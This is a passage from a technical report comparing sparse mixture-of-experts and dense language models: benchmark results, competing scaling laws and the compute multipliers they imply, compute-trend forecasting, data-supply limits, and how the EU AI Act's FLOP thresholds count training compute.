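| Dense | 12.6 billion | 252 billion | 57.3 | 24.8 | 5.1 |
| Sparse, 256 experts | 5.3 billion | 494 billion | 60.6 | 29.5 | 12.1 |
| Dense | 29.6 billion | 592 billion | 62.7 | 47.0 | 18.9 |
| Sparse, 64 experts | 7.5 billion | 2,128 billion | 63.2 | 48.4 | 16.9 |

The sparse models did better on the English tasks at every size, so their advantage doesn't depend entirely on ignoring communication. At the largest size, the gain was only half a point. This may mean the advantage shrinks with scale, as Artetxe and colleagues found, but the largest sparse model also had fewer experts. In the middle group, going from 64 to 256 experts raised the English score by two points without making the steps longer.

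In this experiment, equal training time meant close to equal operations. By the 6ND rule, the three sparse models used 32%, 18% and 9% fewer operations than their dense counterparts, so they ran only somewhat less efficiently. That efficiency depended on software that divided the work well among the chips. For a related model with 64 experts, Du and colleagues tried three ways of dividing it, and the step time ranged from 1.05 to 1.98 seconds. With the slowest method, the same training time would have covered only about half as many tokens as with the fastest.

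The sparse models were also trained on between 2 and 3.6 times as much text. That is a fair use of the time saved if more text is available, but a developer with a limited supply would have to repeat data. The sparse models also stored far more parameters than they used, so they needed more memory for the same training time. The experiment resolves the objection about communication, but the objection about memory still applies to developers who must buy extra chips just to hold the experts.

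### Whether reasoning improves as much as loss

A lower loss means better predictions across all kinds of text. Much of that improvement could come from remembering more facts, so a lower loss doesn't guarantee an equal gain in solving problems.

The time-matched results are mixed. On GSM8K, the sparse model in the middle group scored seven points higher than the dense one, more than double its score. Both scores were low, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. In the largest group, the sparse model scored two points lower on GSM8K, despite being slightly ahead on the English tasks and MMLU. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a two-point difference between models at this level could easily be chance.

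Li, Xuyang and colleagues fine-tuned their 6.5-billion-parameter models to follow instructions and tested them on 16 benchmarks. They compared the sparse model with the dense one that had nearly twice its training compute. The sparse model scored higher on 12 of the 16, including GSM8K (15.5 against 13.3) and a set of Chinese math exam problems (15.7 against 9.9). Its gains therefore extended beyond factual knowledge, but the two models were close on most tests, and many scores were low.

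The sparse model trained on repeated data had almost the same loss as the dense model with more compute (0.4590 against 0.4594), but after fine-tuning it did worse on 11 of the 16 benchmarks and better on only four. Its MMLU score fell to 24.6%, about what random guessing would give, and its GSM8K score fell to 11.2%. The reasoning average stayed high because the score on one benchmark, a set of puzzles based on short stories, jumped from 35.6 to 48.9. Scores on the other two reasoning tests fell, though the researchers say that repeating data had little effect on reasoning. The dense model had seen almost twice as much distinct text, so the sparse model's lower scores may be due more to less varied data than to its sparse design.

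Training data can also affect these scores more than architecture does. Before fine-tuning, OLMoE scored about the same as the dense OLMo-7B on MMLU, but on GSM8K it scored 3% and the dense model 32.5%. After fine-tuning on data that included more mathematics, OLMoE scored 40.5% and the dense model 25%. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that OLMoE's pre-training data contained relatively little mathematics. To test whether sparsity itself helps or harms reasoning, researchers would have to train both models on the same data at every stage and repeat the runs often enough to distinguish small differences from chance.

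## Scaling laws for sparse models

A scaling law is a formula that predicts loss from model size, training tokens and design. Researchers fit it to many training runs, most of them small. An experiment compares sparse and dense models at only a few sizes, but with scaling laws for both kinds, an analyst can calculate how much compute a dense model would need to match a sparse one, even at sizes nobody has trained. The published laws disagree widely. With one in 64 experts active and a budget of about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, their estimates of the compute a dense model would need range from 2 to 21 times that of the sparse model.

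### Turning a loss difference into a compute multiplier

Suppose the loss of dense models falls with training compute C as

L = k × C^(−0.05)

where k is a constant, and a sparse model reaches a loss 2% lower than a dense model with the same compute. To match it, the dense model needs m times the compute, where m^(−0.05) = 0.98. This gives

m = 0.98^(−1/0.05) = 0.98^(−20) ≈ 1.5

This m is the compute multiplier. Loss falls so slowly with compute that a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute, and a small error in the exponent noticeably changes m.

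Most recent laws also include a floor, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can reach a loss of zero. With a floor L₀ and an exponent a, the multiplier becomes

m = ((dense loss − L₀) ÷ (sparse loss − L₀))^(1/a)

*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives a curve of this kind for sparse models with a trillion total parameters, with a floor of 1.87 and an exponent of 0.158. The table shows what a 2% lower loss is worth on this curve and on three curves without a floor.

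| Loss curve | Compute multiplier for a 2% lower loss |
|---|---|
| No floor, exponent 0.03 | 2.0 |
| No floor, exponent 0.05 | 1.5 |
| No floor, exponent 0.10 | 1.2 |
| Floor 1.87, exponent 0.158, at 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.1 |
| Floor 1.87, exponent 0.158, at 6 × 10²² FLOP | 4.6 |

When the loss is close to the floor, 2% of the total loss is a large part of the reduction still possible. At 6 × 10²² FLOP, the predicted loss is 2.06, which is 0.19 above the floor. If the floor were 1.80 and the exponent stayed the same, the multiplier at that compute would be 3.0 instead of 4.6. Nobody can measure the floor directly, so a multiplier calculated from a small loss difference in a large model is very uncertain.

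### A law in which the gains fade

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, fitted the first widely cited law for sparse language models. They trained 168 models, including dense ones, with six sizes, three routing methods and up to 512 experts per sparse layer. Each token used one expert, and every other layer was sparse. The largest model had 200 billion total parameters. The law is

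log L = a log Nₐ + b log Ê + c log Nₐ log Ê + d

where Nₐ is the number of active parameters and Ê is the number of experts, adjusted so that the benefit levels off when there are very many.

The third term makes the gain from extra experts depend on model size. For the best routing method, b is −0.108 and c is 0.009, so the effect of extra experts is proportional to −0.108 + 0.009 log Nₐ. This is −0.036 at 100 million active parameters and −0.027 at a billion, and it reaches zero at about a trillion, where extra experts stop helping. Using unrounded coefficients, Clark and colleagues put this cutoff at 937 billion. The cutoffs for the other two routing methods are 85 and 83 billion, so a better routing method can keep extra experts useful in much larger models.

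They also define a sparse model's effective parameter count as the size of the dense model that would have the same loss. With 64 experts, their coefficients give an effective count of 460 million for a model with 100 million active parameters, 3.1 billion for one with 1 billion, and 21 billion for one with 10 billion. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the ratios of effective to active parameters, 4.6, 3.1 and 2.1, are also compute multipliers.

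### A law in which they do not

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, reached the opposite conclusion after varying training length and expert size, both of which Clark and colleagues had held fixed. They describe expert size by granularity, G, the inner width of an ordinary feed-forward block divided by that of an expert. At a granularity of 8, each full-size expert is split into eight smaller ones and each token uses eight times as many experts, so the number of active parameters stays the same.

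Smaller experts allow more combinations. *The power of fine-grained experts* (2025) gives the example of text on three topics in three languages. With one expert per token, a model needs nine experts to cover every pairing. With two smaller experts per token, it needs only six, three for the topics and three for the languages.

Krajewski and colleagues ran more than 100 experiments on models with 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters, trained on 16 to 130 billion tokens. Each sparse layer stored 64 times as many expert parameters as a token used. Their law is

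L = L₀ + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

where N is total parameters, D is training tokens and the other letters are fitted constants. Without the granularity term, this is the Chinchilla law, which DeepMind researchers introduced for dense models in 2022. Krajewski and colleagues fitted a law of that form to dense models too, and found the best size, training length and granularity for each budget.

"Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts" concludes that a sparse model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and that this ratio exceeds 40 above 10²⁵ FLOP. Recalculating the ratio from the paper's rounded coefficients gives 19 at 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP but only 26 at 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Rounding may explain much of the shortfall, since lowering both exponents in the dense scaling law by 0.0005 raises the second ratio from 26 to 33.

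Later studies also found that smaller experts help, but only up to a point. Tian and colleagues found the lowest loss at an inner width of about a sixth of the model's width. Zhu and colleagues recommend between a quarter and an eighth for their masked-word models, and *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (Liew, Shinzato and Dong, 2026) found that the same range works best. Very small experts make routing harder and add overhead. In one of Krajewski and colleagues' small models, a granularity of 8 gave faster progress per hour than 16, although 16 was better per token.

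### Why the two laws disagree

Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens. That is 130 tokens per active parameter for a model with 1 billion active parameters, but only 0.14 for a model at the predicted cutoff of 937 billion. No developer would train a model that size on so little text. Krajewski and colleagues argue that sparse models need longer training to show their advantage, so comparing ever larger models on the same amount of text eventually favours dense ones. Tian and colleagues give the same explanation. Clark and colleagues also warned that their numbers held only for 130 billion tokens and that the cutoff would probably rise with longer training.

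Training length probably isn't the whole explanation, because the law of Krajewski and colleagues doesn't reproduce the fading when the number of tokens is fixed. At 130 billion tokens, its data term is 0.72 for sparse models of any size and 1.04 for dense ones. The size term favours the dense model by at most about 0.05, so the sparse model always has the lower predicted loss. With full-size experts, the multiplier rises from about 7 at 100 million active parameters to about 11 at a billion, while in the earlier law it falls from 4.6 to 3.1.

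The two laws therefore disagree even about models trained for the same length of time. The two groups trained on different text and used different routers, and Krajewski and colleagues made every layer sparse instead of every other layer. Tian and colleagues also point out that Krajewski's group used the same training settings throughout, although the best learning rate and batch size change with the compute budget.

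A later law includes both effects. In Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, the number of experts changes the exponents as well as the constants:

L = a Ê^δ Nₐ^(α + γ ln Ê) + b Ê^ω D^(β + ζ ln Ê) + L₀

They chose this form so that the gain from experts could shrink as models grow on a fixed amount of text, and increase as a model of fixed size trains for longer. Whether the gain shrinks depends on how fast developers add text as they enlarge their models. In the fit, which covers models with up to 32 experts, the savings grow with model size when each model is trained on the best number of tokens for its budget. The shrinking gain that Clark and colleagues observed is real for their setup, but it is poor evidence about models whose training data grows with their size.

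### The best sparsity with unlimited memory

The best level of sparsity depends on what limits the developer. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, define sparsity S as the share of experts that a token doesn't use, and fit

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ N^γ) + L₀

The last term before the floor lets the effect of sparsity depend on total size. In their fits, greater sparsity always lowers the loss when only compute is fixed. As sparsity increases, the best model has more total parameters and fewer active ones, which leaves compute for more tokens. The gain from sparsity was similar at every budget they tested. Sarkar and colleagues later fitted a law of the same form to their own models and also found that greater sparsity lowered the achievable loss at every budget.

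Like other comparisons by operation count, these results do not account for memory use or communication. The multiplier may also overstate the gain on some tasks. Abnar and colleagues found that sparse and dense models with equal loss did about equally well on most tests, but that sparser models did worse on reading comprehension. They suggest that reading comprehension tasks benefit from more computation per token.

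### The best sparsity with limited memory

If the total number of parameters is fixed too, the best level of sparsity is below the maximum, as the experiments with equal total parameters also showed. Abnar and colleagues found that the best sparsity rises with total size. They write in one section that a larger budget lowers the best sparsity, but in their discussion that it raises it.

The scaling law from Ludziejewski and colleagues supports the first answer. They fitted it to more than 280 training runs, with up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters. Each token used one full-size expert. The table shows the best number of experts when the finished model and its stored attention data for 16,000 tokens must fit in a given amount of memory. One expert means a dense model.

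| Training budget | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² FLOP | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ FLOP | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 | 1 | 16 |

A developer with a fixed memory limit can spend a larger compute budget on more tokens or on more arithmetic per token. Extra tokens help less and less, so beyond some budget, using all the parameters on every token is better.

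At small compute budgets, sparse models can outperform dense models without using more memory. Ludziejewski and colleagues trained a dense model with 1.1 billion parameters and sparse models with two and four experts, all with the same total parameters and compute. Both sparse models had a lower loss than the dense model, and they needed 36% and 61% fewer operations per token, respectively. As a cautious rule of thumb, they suggest that a sparse model with n experts, for n up to eight, will outperform a compute-optimal dense model of the same total size if it trains on n times as many tokens.

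Zhao and colleagues, from the Chinese company Tencent, asked a different question. They fixed total parameters and tokens, and let compute rise with the number of active parameters. Their "comprehensive" law is

L = (eK + f/K + mR² + nR) × (1/N^α + k/Nₐ^α + hNₐ/N) + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/Nₐ^α + L₀

where K is the number of active experts and R is the fraction of them that every token shares. They fitted it to models with up to 3.4 billion total parameters and 50 billion tokens, then checked it on models with up to 9 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Its average error was 0.006, compared with 0.015 and 0.018 for two earlier laws refitted to the same data.

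The first bracket is lowest when K = √(f/e), or about seven active experts. The best active share is 40% of the parameters for a 30-billion-parameter model and 22% for a 671-billion-parameter model. Both shares are below 100%, even though this calculation includes no penalty for extra compute, because Zhao and colleagues raised the active share by using fewer, larger experts, which leaves the router less choice.

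For practical use they recommend activating 5 to 9% of the parameters, because beyond that point activating another 1% lowers the loss by less than 0.005. That threshold is arbitrary, and reducing it to 0.001 raises the recommendation for a 671-billion-parameter model from 5% to 12%. DeepSeek-V3, which is that size, activates 5.5%.

Liew and colleagues studied designs that have to fit limits on both memory and operations per token. With a fixed number of training tokens and models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters, they found

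L ∝ N^(−0.052) × E^0.023 × K^(−0.018)

where E is the number of experts and K the number active. Total parameters alone explained 93% of the variation in the logarithm of the loss, and active parameters alone explained 64%. By this formula, halving the number of active experts costs as much as a 27% larger model gains.

The formula also implies that a model with 256 experts, 16 of them active, is slightly worse than one of the same total size with 128 experts, 8 of them active. The model with 256 experts has to be narrower or shallower to stay within the memory limit. Liew and colleagues tested both designs at several model sizes and training lengths, and the one with 128 experts did better in every comparison. They recommend filling the available memory first, then activating as many experts as the operation limit allows, without adding more experts than necessary.

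### Efficiency leverage and its test

Tian and colleagues, from Ant Group, fitted a law for the multiplier itself, which they call efficiency leverage. They trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion total parameters, using budgets of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in the main experiments. They adjusted the learning rate and batch size to each budget. The law is

multiplier = Â^(a + d log C + γ(log G)² + β log G)

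where C is the sparse model's training compute, Â is the share of experts active plus about 0.016, and G is twice the model's width divided by an expert's inner width. (This G is half the granularity in the law of Krajewski and colleagues.) The published coefficients reproduce the paper's predictions if the logarithm of C is to base 10 and that of G to base 2.

For a model with 3.1% of its experts active, a G of 12 and a budget of 10²² FLOP, the exponent is

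1.23 − 0.0761 × 22 + 0.0167 × 3.585² − 0.117 × 3.585 ≈ −0.65

and the multiplier is 0.0473^(−0.65), or about 7.2. Adding experts helps less and less because of the 0.016 in Â. Even an unlimited number of experts would give a multiplier of no more than about 14 at this budget.

To test the law, Tian and colleagues trained a sparse model with 0.85 billion active and 17.5 billion total parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, on the same trillion tokens. The dense model learned faster at first, but their final losses were within 0.01 of each other. By the 6ND rule, the sparse run used 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOP and the dense one 3.7 × 10²², a ratio of 7.2, compared with the 6.5 that the law predicts for this design and budget.

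This is a good result for a budget 17 times larger than any in the main experiments, but the multiplier of 7.2 is approximate. If the sparse model's loss was 0.01 higher, as the plots seem to show, that gap would correspond to about 10% of compute on a curve with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, or about 40% on the curve of Zhao and colleagues at a loss near 2.06. The true multiplier could then be about 5 to 7.

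The benchmark results also varied considerably. The sparse model had the higher average, 45.5 against 44.0, and did better on two reading comprehension tests, where the findings of Abnar and colleagues suggest it would do worse. But on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it scored 35.7 and the dense model scored 48.0.

The law also fits an experiment by another group. The OLMoE model, which uses 8 of 64 experts, needed about a third of the operations to match a dense model. For that sparsity and budget, the law predicts a multiplier of 2.3 to 2.9, depending on expert size.

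### The multipliers compared

The table compares three laws at the same sparsity (one sixty-fourth of the expert parameters active) and at three of the budgets for which Krajewski and colleagues list an optimal design. All values are calculated from the published coefficients. The figures for Clark and colleagues assume their fixed 130 billion tokens, and those for Tian and colleagues assume a G of 12.

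| Law | 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP | 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | 4.0 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 19 | 21 | 26 |
| Tian and colleagues | 6.0 | 8.9 | 19 |

The other laws predict loss, and not all of them allow a comparison with dense models. Zhao et al. and Liew et al. compare sparse designs only with one another. Ludziejewski et al. express the advantage over dense models as a percentage of compute saved, which can be converted to a multiplier. A saving of 40%, for instance, is a multiplier of 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7.

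Tian and colleagues suggest that their multipliers are lower than those of Krajewski and colleagues partly because their own models were less sparse. But the table uses the same sparsity for both, and the multipliers still differ by more than a factor of two at the two smaller budgets. The training settings may explain some of this difference. For budgets up to about 10²² FLOP, the law of Tian and colleagues is the most credible of the three, because it correctly predicted a larger run and agrees with OLMoE. The 0.7 in the last column of the first row describes a model with 7 trillion active parameters trained on 130 billion tokens, so it has no practical meaning.

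### Slope or constant

A multiplier can stay the same at every budget or grow with it. If dense loss above the floor falls as k₁C^(−p) and sparse loss as k₂C^(−q), setting the two equal gives

m = (k₁/k₂)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the second factor is 1 and sparsity changes only the constant. If q is larger than p, the sparse curve is steeper and the advantage keeps growing.

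The coefficients of Krajewski and colleagues imply exponents of 0.0633 for dense models and 0.0645 for sparse models at a fixed granularity, when each model is trained on the optimal number of tokens. With those exponents, a thousandfold larger budget raises the multiplier by only 15%, so almost all of the large advantage they find for sparse models is a constant factor. Tian and colleagues find faster growth. With 3.1% of experts active, the multiplier rises by 26% for every tenfold increase in compute and doubles over a thousandfold increase.

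Theory offers some support for equal slopes. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, derives an upper limit on a sparse model's error:

error ≲ Nₐ^(−2s/d) + Nₐ/n + (routing term)/n

Here n is the number of training examples, s describes how smooth the target function is, and d is the effective dimension of the data. The exponents are the same as for dense models once active parameters replace total ones. The routing term grows only with the logarithm of the number of experts. But this is a worst-case bound for an idealized model, and a trained router could do better.

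Most of the evidence suggests that sparsity mainly changes the constant in the scaling law, and possibly makes the slope slightly steeper. A change in slope becomes important for large models. For a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's (3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP), the law of Tian and colleagues gives a multiplier of about 13 at 3.1% active. If the advantage stopped growing at 10²² FLOP, the multiplier would be about 7.

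No published law covers runs of that size, as the gap between experiments and predictions shows.

| Law | Scale of the experiments | Scale of the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | 200 billion total parameters | cutoff at 937 billion active |
| Krajewski and colleagues | about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at most | beyond 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | 2.7 billion active parameters | 12 to 19 billion active at 10²² FLOP, and budgets up to 10²⁴ |
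| Tian and colleagues | 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, with one test at 5 × 10²¹ | 10²² FLOP |
| Zhao and colleagues | 3.4 billion total parameters, with checks up to 9 billion | 1 trillion total |

If Krajewski and colleagues trained their largest sparse model, with about 86 million active parameters, on the full 130 billion tokens, the training took about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Their prediction for 10²⁵ FLOP then extrapolates by a factor of about 150,000. Laws with quite different constants can also fit small runs well. Krajewski and colleagues fitted a floor of 0.47 and a data exponent of 0.147 for sparse models, while Zhao and colleagues fitted 1.82 and 0.469. Part of the difference comes from the data, but a law with a higher floor and a steeper exponent can also give nearly the same curve over a narrow range and a very different one far beyond it.

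### How many tokens per active parameter

A developer with a fixed compute budget also has to choose between more active parameters and more tokens. Ludziejewski and colleagues and Tian and colleagues both find that sparse models should have fewer active parameters than dense ones and train on more tokens. Adding active parameters helps less because the extra experts provide capacity, and more tokens help because each expert sees only some of them.

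The table gives the best number of training tokens per active parameter. For Tian and colleagues, the number of active parameters is taken to be the training FLOP per token divided by six. The budgets for Krajewski and colleagues are 1.9 × 10²⁰ and 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

| Fit | Type of model | About 10²⁰ FLOP | About 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | Dense | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| Ludziejewski and colleagues | 32 experts, 1 used | 37 | 11 |
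| Tian and colleagues | Dense | 29 | 19 |
| Tian and colleagues | 7.8% of experts active | 68 | 62 |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Dense | 44 | 43 |
| Krajewski and colleagues | One sixty-fourth active | 29 | 20 |

In contrast, the fits of Krajewski and colleagues give fewer tokens per active parameter for sparse models than for dense ones. Ludziejewski and colleagues' result may also not hold at larger compute budgets. In their table, the optimal number of tokens grows as C^0.48 for dense models and as C^0.37 for models with 32 experts. If those trends continued, the two numbers would be equal at about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and above that the sparse model would need fewer tokens than the dense one.

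Tian and colleagues found the reverse trend, with the optimal number of tokens growing slightly faster for sparse models (C^0.49) than for dense ones (C^0.46). Zhu and colleagues found C^0.525 for their sparse masked-word models, though part of that may come from the training method, since the model learns only from the masked words.

Developers of large sparse models use far more text than any of these fits recommends. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 400 tokens per active parameter and Qwen3-235B-A22B on about 1,600. The compute-optimal ratio minimizes loss for a given training budget and ignores the cost of using the model afterwards. A smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Ludziejewski and colleagues include this cost by setting a joint budget of

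6 × active parameters × training tokens + 2 × active parameters × tokens processed in use

When the compute budget includes inference as well as training, sparse models beat dense ones at smaller total sizes than when it includes only training, because sparse models need fewer operations per token at inference.

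## Effects on compute trends, forecasts and legal thresholds

A twofold error barely shows on a chart covering many powers of ten. It matters more when a forecast depends on a few very large runs, or when a law sets a limit at a fixed number of operations. Sparse models cause a further problem even if the estimate is exact, because they can be as capable as dense models trained with several times the compute.

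### The trend that seemed to end in 2018

The forum post *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* argued in 2021 that the largest training runs had almost stopped growing. Their compute had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, growing roughly tenfold per year, but doubled less than once in the next three years. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, held the record in 2017 at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, and GPT-3 reached only about 3 × 10²³ in 2020. Returning to the old trend would have taken a run 100 times larger than GPT-3's, which the post estimated would cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

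The arithmetic errors in the post's GShard estimates did not affect this argument, because the largest runs set the trend and neither GShard model was among them. Correcting the errors puts the sparse model at 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, less than a twentieth of GPT-3's compute, and raises the dense model to 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, about half of GPT-3's. Even if the dense model's chips had run at peak speed for the whole six weeks, the total would have been only 1.4 times GPT-3's.

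The AlphaStar estimate was the one that mattered. Different readings of DeepMind's description gave anything from 6 × 10²² to 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a commenter pointed out that the highest figure would have kept the trend roughly on track.

Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, found that two versions of AlphaGo passed 10²³ FLOP in 2017 and that no model of similar scale followed until Meena in 2020. But the AlphaGo models had used more than ten times as much compute as anything before them, so a trend measured from that point would look flat. Across all notable models, Epoch AI found that training compute grew by a factor of 4.1 per year from 2010 to May 2024.

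The largest training runs then began growing again. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a page updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020 (90% interval of four to six times), or about 10,000-fold in all. The largest run it lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 1,600 times GPT-3's compute. The post was right that tenfold growth per year had ended, but wrong to treat a three-year pause as a guide to later growth.

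### What Epoch AI's database measures

Three of the database's conventions affect how sparse models appear in these trends. Epoch AI counts only the experts that a token uses, prefers operation counts to hardware estimates, and makes no adjustment for number format.

Counting only active experts means the trend measures arithmetic, whatever the model's design. Preferring operation counts also helps, because a hardware estimate that assumes typical utilization would be far too high for a sparse run like Trinity Large's. Not adjusting for number format has probably had little effect so far, because FP8 has sped up the training of sparse models only modestly.

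When developers publish neither chip time nor token counts, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from benchmark scores. It fits curves to models whose compute is known, then uses them to estimate another model's compute from its scores. Epoch AI tested this method by leaving out known models one at a time, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Among the examples it lists, the largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, an earlier sparse model from DeepSeek. The estimate was 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with a true value of 1.0 × 10²⁴.

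If the curves come mostly from dense models, we would expect the method to overestimate a sparse model's compute, because it in effect estimates the compute a dense model would have needed for the same scores. One case can't establish that sparsity causes the overestimate, since better data would have the same effect, and the method also overestimated the compute of the dense Qwen2.5 72B by a factor of 1.9. Still, the compute figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from benchmark scores, so they may be too high if those models are sparse.

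Total parameters are a much worse guide to trends. The largest GShard model had 600 billion in 2020, more than Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B had in 2024. Yet training Llama took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at least 4,500 times GShard's operation count. A chart of total parameters would also show almost no growth between the largest Switch Transformer in 2021 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 2026, since each has about 1.6 trillion parameters.

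### Entering sparsity in a forecast once

Forecasters often combine compute with better methods in a single quantity, effective compute:

effective compute = training operations × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a newer method needs for the same result. Sparsity contributes to algorithmic efficiency, and the compute multiplier is an estimate of that contribution.

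Suppose a forecaster expects raw training compute to grow fivefold per year for two years, or 25-fold in total, while developers switch from dense models to sparse ones with a multiplier of 7. Leaving aside other improvements, effective compute grows 25 × 7 = 175-fold.

The opposite mistake is to count the factor of 7 twice. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by comparing how much compute older and newer models needed to reach the same performance. If the newer models are sparse, the estimate already includes the benefit of sparsity, so multiplying by 7 again would wrongly give 1,225. Compute figures inferred from benchmark scores can cause the same error, because they already include part of the efficiency gain. Epoch AI advises leaving such figures out of any study of how benchmark scores depend on compute.

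A forecast that starts from the number of chips also has to allow for lower utilization. If chip capacity grows 25-fold but utilization falls from 40% to 25% when developers switch to sparse models, operations grow only about 16-fold. Effective compute then grows about 109-fold.

Extrapolating the gain as a steady yearly rate would also be wrong, because a developer can switch from dense to sparse only once. Making sparse models even sparser brings a limited further gain, which under the law of Tian and colleagues would at most about double a multiplier of 7. Under the same law, the multiplier also rises with compute, which would add another 38% over a 25-fold increase, but nobody has tested the law at the scale of today's largest runs.

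*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission, says that measuring algorithmic efficiency at the frontier is prohibitively expensive. Forecasters therefore have to choose a range of efficiency values, and the published multipliers justify a wide one.

### Whether sparse models run out of text sooner

Vladimir Nesov argues in *Slowdown After 2028* that sparse models save compute but use more data. He cites scaling experiments in which the best number of tokens per active parameter was about three times that of a dense model when one-eighth of the model was active, and about six times when one thirty-second was active. Meta found 40 tokens per parameter to be best for its dense Llama 3 405B, so he suggests 120 tokens per active parameter at one-eighth active and 240 at one thirty-second.

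Since compute is six times active parameters times tokens, a run with r tokens per active parameter needs

tokens = √(compute × r ÷ 6)

The table applies this to the two budgets Nesov considers, which he expected training systems to make possible in 2026 and around 2028. The dense column uses the same formula.

| Training compute | Dense (r = 40) | One-eighth active (r = 120) | One thirty-second active (r = 240) |
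|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 160 trillion tokens | 280 trillion | 400 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 580 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

For comparison, Llama 4 Scout trained on about 40 trillion tokens, and Nesov puts the whole unfiltered Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, at about 240 trillion before 2023. Developers can train on the same text more than once, and Nesov cites a 2023 study in which about five passes were nearly as good as new data and up to 15 were still somewhat useful. Five passes over 40 trillion tokens would provide 200 trillion, half of what the sparsest model would need at the smaller budget. At the larger budget, developers would need 14 passes even with 100 trillion tokens of text.

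One commenter replied that repeating data might help less than the repetition study suggests, because the study used datasets of less than a trillion tokens, and a much larger dataset may already explain the same facts many times in different words. Nesov answered that in some cases the loss in the study kept falling for up to 60 passes, and that repeating good text can work better than adding new text of poor quality. Another commenter suggested that models could write their own training data in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Generating huge amounts of unchecked text wouldn't work.

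The argument also depends on the token ratios, on which the scaling laws differ. Krajewski and colleagues found that sparse models need fewer tokens per active parameter than dense ones. Ludziejewski and colleagues found that the extra data a sparse model needs shrinks as compute budgets grow. A sixfold ratio at 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP is therefore a long extrapolation.

Even if the ratio holds, a sparse model that runs out of data sooner will not necessarily be less capable. So although Nesov's argument is a good reason to expect text to run short, it is a weaker reason to prefer dense models when that happens. By the formula above, a sparse model with a sixfold ratio would reach any given data limit with a sixth of the compute a dense model would need. If compute grows fivefold per year, it would get there a little over a year earlier. But if its compute multiplier is above 6, it would be better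 than a dense model at the same limit. Small-scale experiments by Li, Xuyang and colleagues support this. With the same compute and the same 68 billion distinct tokens, a sparse model trained on the text repeatedly had a lower loss than a dense model trained on it once.

### How European law counts compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers of such models must assess and reduce systemic risks, among other duties. The European Commission also uses a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP to help decide whether a model that can generate language, or images or video from text, counts as general-purpose. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

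The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow providers to estimate training compute from chip time or by counting operations, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. Providers must document their assumptions. Operations count equally in every number format.

At the 10²³ line, only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters counts. At the 10²⁵ line, the total is cumulative and covers anything that improves the model's capabilities before release. According to the European Commission, this includes:

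- generating synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible, including any text the provider later discards
- training any earlier model whose parameters the new one starts from, which would cover the dense model behind an upcycled sparse one

Providers can leave out recomputed activations, failed experiments, evaluations, and the training of reward or teacher models. Since recomputation doesn't count, a hardware estimate should use MFU instead of HFU, though the guidelines refer only to "GPU utilisation".

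The general rule for counting operations is to multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass, which handles sparse models correctly. The guidelines offer 6ND with total parameters only as a shortcut for some large dense models, and they don't give a version for mixtures of experts. Erben and colleagues give one that counts only active parameters, and they add that hardware estimates account for expert sparsity "naturally". That is true if a provider uses its own run's utilization, but not if an outsider assumes a figure typical of dense models.

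A doubtful footnote in the guidelines says the 6ND shortcut is safe if the number of parameters is well above a twelfth of the text length in tokens. Kaplan and colleagues, whom the guidelines cite for the formula, stated that condition for the model's width. As written, a model with a billion parameters would pass for texts of up to 12 billion tokens, so the test excludes nothing in practice.

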